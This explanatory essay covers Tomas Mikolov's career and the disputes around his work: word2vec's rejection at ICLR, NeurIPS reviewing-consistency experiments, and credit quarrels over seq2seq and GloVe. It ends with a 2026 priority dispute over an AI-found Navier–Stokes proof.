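Mikolov left the Czech institute CIIRC in 2025. In CIIRC's *Background to the departure of top scientist Mikolov*, the institute's scientific director, Vladimír Mařík, said the decision was partly meant to draw attention to the problems of Czech research. Mařík called the evaluation of Mikolov's grant proposals "amateurish and unqualified" and said that bureaucrats who do not understand the field increasingly make the decisions. These are Mařík's words rather than Mikolov's, and CIIRC has an interest in the matter because it competes for the same grants. But the institute also cites experts elsewhere in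 Czech academia who consider the system opaque and too bureaucratic.

American researchers have more money, but it is also unevenly spread. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in 2025, although its total funding held steady, and that the share of applications it approved fell from 26% to 19%. The United States also offers shared computing to researchers across the country, and a pilot programme for AI supported about 900 teams in its first two and a half years. Yet between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of such national resources. More public compute would help Czech groups too, but someone would still have to decide which projects get it, and CIIRC complains that the Czech system does this badly.

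## Who gets credit, and what the research system rewards

In December 2012 Yoshua Bengio invited Mikolov to submit a paper to a new conference, ICLR. Mikolov wrote *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) over the Christmas holidays and admits that it was not very well written. ICLR rejected the paper, although by his account the conference accepted about 70% of submissions that year. It let him present the work in a workshop, which he does not count as a publication.

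Mikolov told TU Delft that one reviewer complained that word2vec ignored word order. Another, he said, pushed him to cite certain papers more extensively, though he had already cited them and they had come out after his own earlier papers, which contained the main idea. The rejected paper supports his claim that the idea came from his earlier work, because it presents word2vec as an extension of a two-step model from his master's thesis and a 2009 conference paper. According to a forum post by lelecao in *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, the ratings included "strong reject".

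The reviewer's complaint about word order was correct, but the reviewer missed how little it mattered. If the window covers the whole sentence, word2vec learns the same thing from "dog bites man" as from "man bites dog". Mikolov and his co-authors conceded in their second paper that word vectors don't capture word order. But ignoring the order helped to make the method fast, and the vectors were still useful.

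The second paper added negative sampling and a way to treat phrases such as "Air Canada" as single units. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, accepted it later in 2013. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer called it "a good paper" and thought the faster training was enough to justify it. Ten years later it won the Test of Time Award. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, noted more than 40,000 citations and credited the second paper with introducing word2vec, although the rejected paper had done so.

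### What he thinks reviewers and careers reward

Mikolov says that when two papers have similar ideas and one adds a dozen unnecessary tweaks, a poor reviewer prefers the complicated one because more work seems to have gone into it. The reviewer dismisses the simple one as something anyone could have done. Mikolov thinks simple ideas that work are the hardest to find, and wishes machine learning were more like physics, where researchers look for a few general theories that explain a lot.

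Word2vec is a weak test of this. The version with more additions was accepted, but the additions made the method better. The field was also sceptical of neural networks for language in general. The winners of a 2018 award for early work in that area told Facebook (2018) that not everyone had received it well, and that a related paper they published in 2007 had been cited only 68 times in ten years. But that scepticism probably doesn't explain the ICLR decision, because neural-network researchers founded the conference.

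Some experimental evidence suggests that needless complication impresses readers. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one with a meaningless equation added. Readers from the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation more highly, but readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Most machine-learning reviewers belong to the latter group. Still, Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that researchers in the field use mathematics to impress, and credit new network designs for gains that came from better tuning.

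His second complaint, which he made to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, is that "publish or perish" discourages risky projects. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans found something similar in biomedicine in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015). Innovative papers were more likely to become highly cited, but the extra reward did not make up for the risk of failing to publish at all. Young researchers who avoid risky projects may therefore be responding rationally to their incentives.

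Open-sourcing, which Mikolov championed, has made it easier for researchers to play safe. As a student, he asked several researchers for their datasets and got none. His own results were so good that hardly anyone believed them, so in 2010 he released his code, which let others check them. People emailed him claiming to have found a bug that explained the results, but they were all wrong, and several large companies adopted the program.

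The same openness has made small changes to other people's models the easiest way to produce a paper. Mikolov says this traps the field in a local optimum, like a climber who only steps uphill and gets stuck on a small hill next to a mountain. He still wants researchers to publish their code. That seems right, since withholding code wouldn't remove the pressure to publish, and it would make small changes much harder to check.

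### Can reviewers recognise good papers?

Mikolov cites "the reviewing experiment at NIPS" as evidence that reviewing is very random. In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review about a tenth of the submissions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%.

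That agreement is partly due to both committees rejecting most submissions. Each accepted about 26% of the papers, and the other rejected roughly half of those. If both had chosen at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 39% of papers, and each would have accepted only about a quarter of the other's choices. The reviewers did better than chance, but their decisions still involved a good deal of luck.

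NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun the process. Reviewing had not become noticeably more arbitrary, although the conference had grown several times larger.

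In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the 2014 scores had predicted citations. They found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, which is almost exactly how Mikolov summarises the experiment. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see.

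None of this shows that reviewers are biased against simple ideas, since bad luck is enough to explain word2vec's rejection. If reviewers chose papers at random, they would reject good simple papers as often as good complicated ones, and even at an acceptance rate of 70% they would reject three in ten.

Mikolov proposes keeping a database of reviewers and scoring them by how well they predict which papers succeed. He says a reviewer can now be constantly wrong and still be asked to review more papers. Keeping records would be easy, but one person reviews too few papers for the scores to mean much. Suppose one reviewer is right 60% of the time and another is only guessing. After 25 papers each, which might take five years, the guesser would match or beat the better reviewer more than a quarter of the time.

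Choosing a measure of success is harder. Acceptance at a big conference brings a paper readers and citations, so reviewers would partly cause the outcomes they were supposed to predict. Reviewers who wanted a high score would also favour fashionable topics and famous authors, so Mikolov's remedy could easily strengthen the herding he complains about. Someone who had championed the original GAN paper, which has 85,000 citations, would score highly, although Mikolov considers GANs over-hyped.

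### The dispute over seq2seq

The day after the 2023 award, Mikolov published a Facebook post about the history of word2vec and his other work. He wrote that before he joined Google he had thought of training a neural language model on pairs of sentences, such as a French sentence followed by its English translation. Given a new French sentence, the model would continue the text with its English translation. By his account, this worked well on short sentences and less well on long ones. He says he discussed the project many times with Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever, two colleagues at Google Brain, who took it over when he left for Facebook. According to him, they then published it as seq2seq without making him a co-author and "forgot to mention" him in the acknowledgements.

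Latent Space's *NeurIPS 2023 Recap* lists the post alongside a debate with Le about credit for seq2seq. Le congratulated Mikolov on the award but said his account was inaccurate. Le said he and his co-authors clearly remembered that Mikolov had not suggested the idea to them and had been highly sceptical when they described it to him. Both sides are recalling conversations from about ten years earlier, and both have an interest in who gets the credit.

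*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), by Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Le, cites Mikolov's doctoral thesis and his 2010 paper on recurrent language models. The acknowledgments list eleven people, not including Mikolov, and the Google Brain team as a whole. He is right about the omission, but it doesn't show where the idea came from.

Sutskever and his co-authors did not claim to be the first either. They credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom, who in 2013 had turned a whole sentence into a vector and back into a sentence. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues, most of them in Montréal, had published a similar pair of networks a few months before Sutskever's paper. Slides from an invited talk at the 2017 IWSLT, a spoken-language translation conference, describe seq2seq as "based on many earlier approaches". So Sutskever and Le could have arrived at the idea without Mikolov.

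Some evidence also supports Mikolov. In 2013 he published a paper with Le and Sutskever on translating single words by matching the word vectors of two languages, so the three had discussed translation. In 2021, well before the dispute, he told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that he had started on neural translation immediately after joining Google in 2012. He therefore probably worked on the problem early, but this doesn't show that he gave the others their solution.

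The two designs are closely related. Both predict a translation y of a sentence x one word at a time:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Mikolov describes a single network that reads x and then continues the sequence. Seq2seq uses one network to compress x into a vector and a second to write y from it. Both were large LSTMs, an improved kind of recurrent network. Sutskever and his co-authors also found that feeding in the source sentence backwards raised the score on a standard English–French test from 25.9 to 30.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Reversing the sentence helped because it put the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. Five such models together reached 34.8, against 33.3 for a conventional translation system.

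Mikolov himself says his version had trouble with long sentences, so this was a substantial advance. But according to the IWSLT slides, seq2seq translation still failed on long sentences until researchers added attention, which lets the second network look back at every word of the source. Today's chatbots, however, translate much as Mikolov describes, with one network that reads a sentence and continues the text.

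Seq2seq won its own Test of Time Award in 2024. In the announcement, Belgrave and colleagues noted its more than 27,000 citations and called it the cornerstone of this two-network design. They did not mention the dispute.

### The dispute over GloVe

In the same post Mikolov wrote that GloVe had "copied many tricks" from word2vec, but was slower, needed more memory and produced worse vectors. He thought GloVe became popular because the Stanford group released vectors trained on much more text, which made comparisons with word2vec unfair.

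GloVe's central calculation is different. Word2vec moves through the text and adjusts its vectors at each word. GloVe first counts how often each word o occurs near each word c in the whole text, and then looks for vectors that satisfy

v(c)·u(o) + b(c) + b′(o) ≈ log(count of o near c)

where b and b′ are adjustable numbers that allow for some words being more common than others. Richard Socher, one of GloVe's three authors, replied to Mikolov on Twitter a few days after the post. He congratulated him on a well-deserved award and found it unclear why Mikolov spoke of copying, since the GloVe paper cited him seven times. Working from the overall counts was a clever idea in its own right, he said, and made the method easier to scale.

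Mikolov's charge concerns the smaller details. For example, the blog post *Everything you know about word2vec is wrong* (2019) claims that GloVe took the idea of two vectors per word from word2vec's code, and that the word2vec papers never mention it. But the second word2vec paper defines an "input" and an "output" vector for each word, and the GloVe paper cites it, so the idea could have come from there.

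Mikolov has a stronger case against the GloVe paper's comparison with word2vec. RaRe Technologies, a company that maintains its own version of word2vec, also criticised the paper's evaluation. Omer Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Ido Dagan then ran a more careful test in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). They trained word2vec, GloVe and two older word-counting methods on the same Wikipedia text, tuned all four similarly, and found that word2vec beat GloVe on every task.

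But Levy and his co-authors also found that much of word2vec's advantage over the older counting methods came from tuning and small design choices. For example, word2vec draws the random words used in negative sampling in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn only 1,000 times as often. When they applied choices like this to the counting methods, most of the gap disappeared. This is awkward for Mikolov, who says reviewers overrate small tweaks, because his own small tweaks were a large part of why word2vec did so well.

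In 2024 GloVe also won a Test-of-Time award for lasting impact from the main professional association for language-processing research (ACL, 2024). Vectors that people can download and use may well have a large impact even if a rival's are slightly better.

### First idea or first working system

Socher replied more broadly that ideas are often "in the air", and that making one work at scale is itself a contribution. He gave the example of his own work on what he called recursive neural networks. He invented them around 2009, then searched for the name and found that researchers had come up with the same idea in the 1980s. Their networks handled vocabularies of about 32 words and, in his view, did not really work. He cited the researchers' work, but it had hardly influenced him.

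Mikolov's career began in much the same way, with a recurrent language model he believed to be new. Jeff Elman had used recurrent networks for language years earlier, with artificial sentences from hand-written grammars. Word vectors also predate word2vec, as *On word embeddings* explains. Mikolov's claim is strongest if credit belongs to whoever first makes an idea work. If it belongs to whoever has the idea first, a good part of his credit should go to Elman, Bengio and others, whom he readily names as influences.

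By that standard, though, most of the credit for seq2seq belongs to Sutskever, Vinyals and Le. Mikolov can reply that Elman's papers were public, while he shared his idea in private with colleagues who then left him out. If his memory is accurate, he deserved at least an acknowledgement, and adding one would have done them no harm. If Le's is accurate, they owed him only the citations he got. Giving all the credit to people who build working systems would also favour whoever has the most compute, the advantage Mikolov objects to in research contests.

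A similar dispute arose in September 2026, after OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. According to the article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If agents can turn a promising method into a finished proof within days, choosing the method becomes a larger part of the achievement, and people will have more reason to fight over who thought of it.
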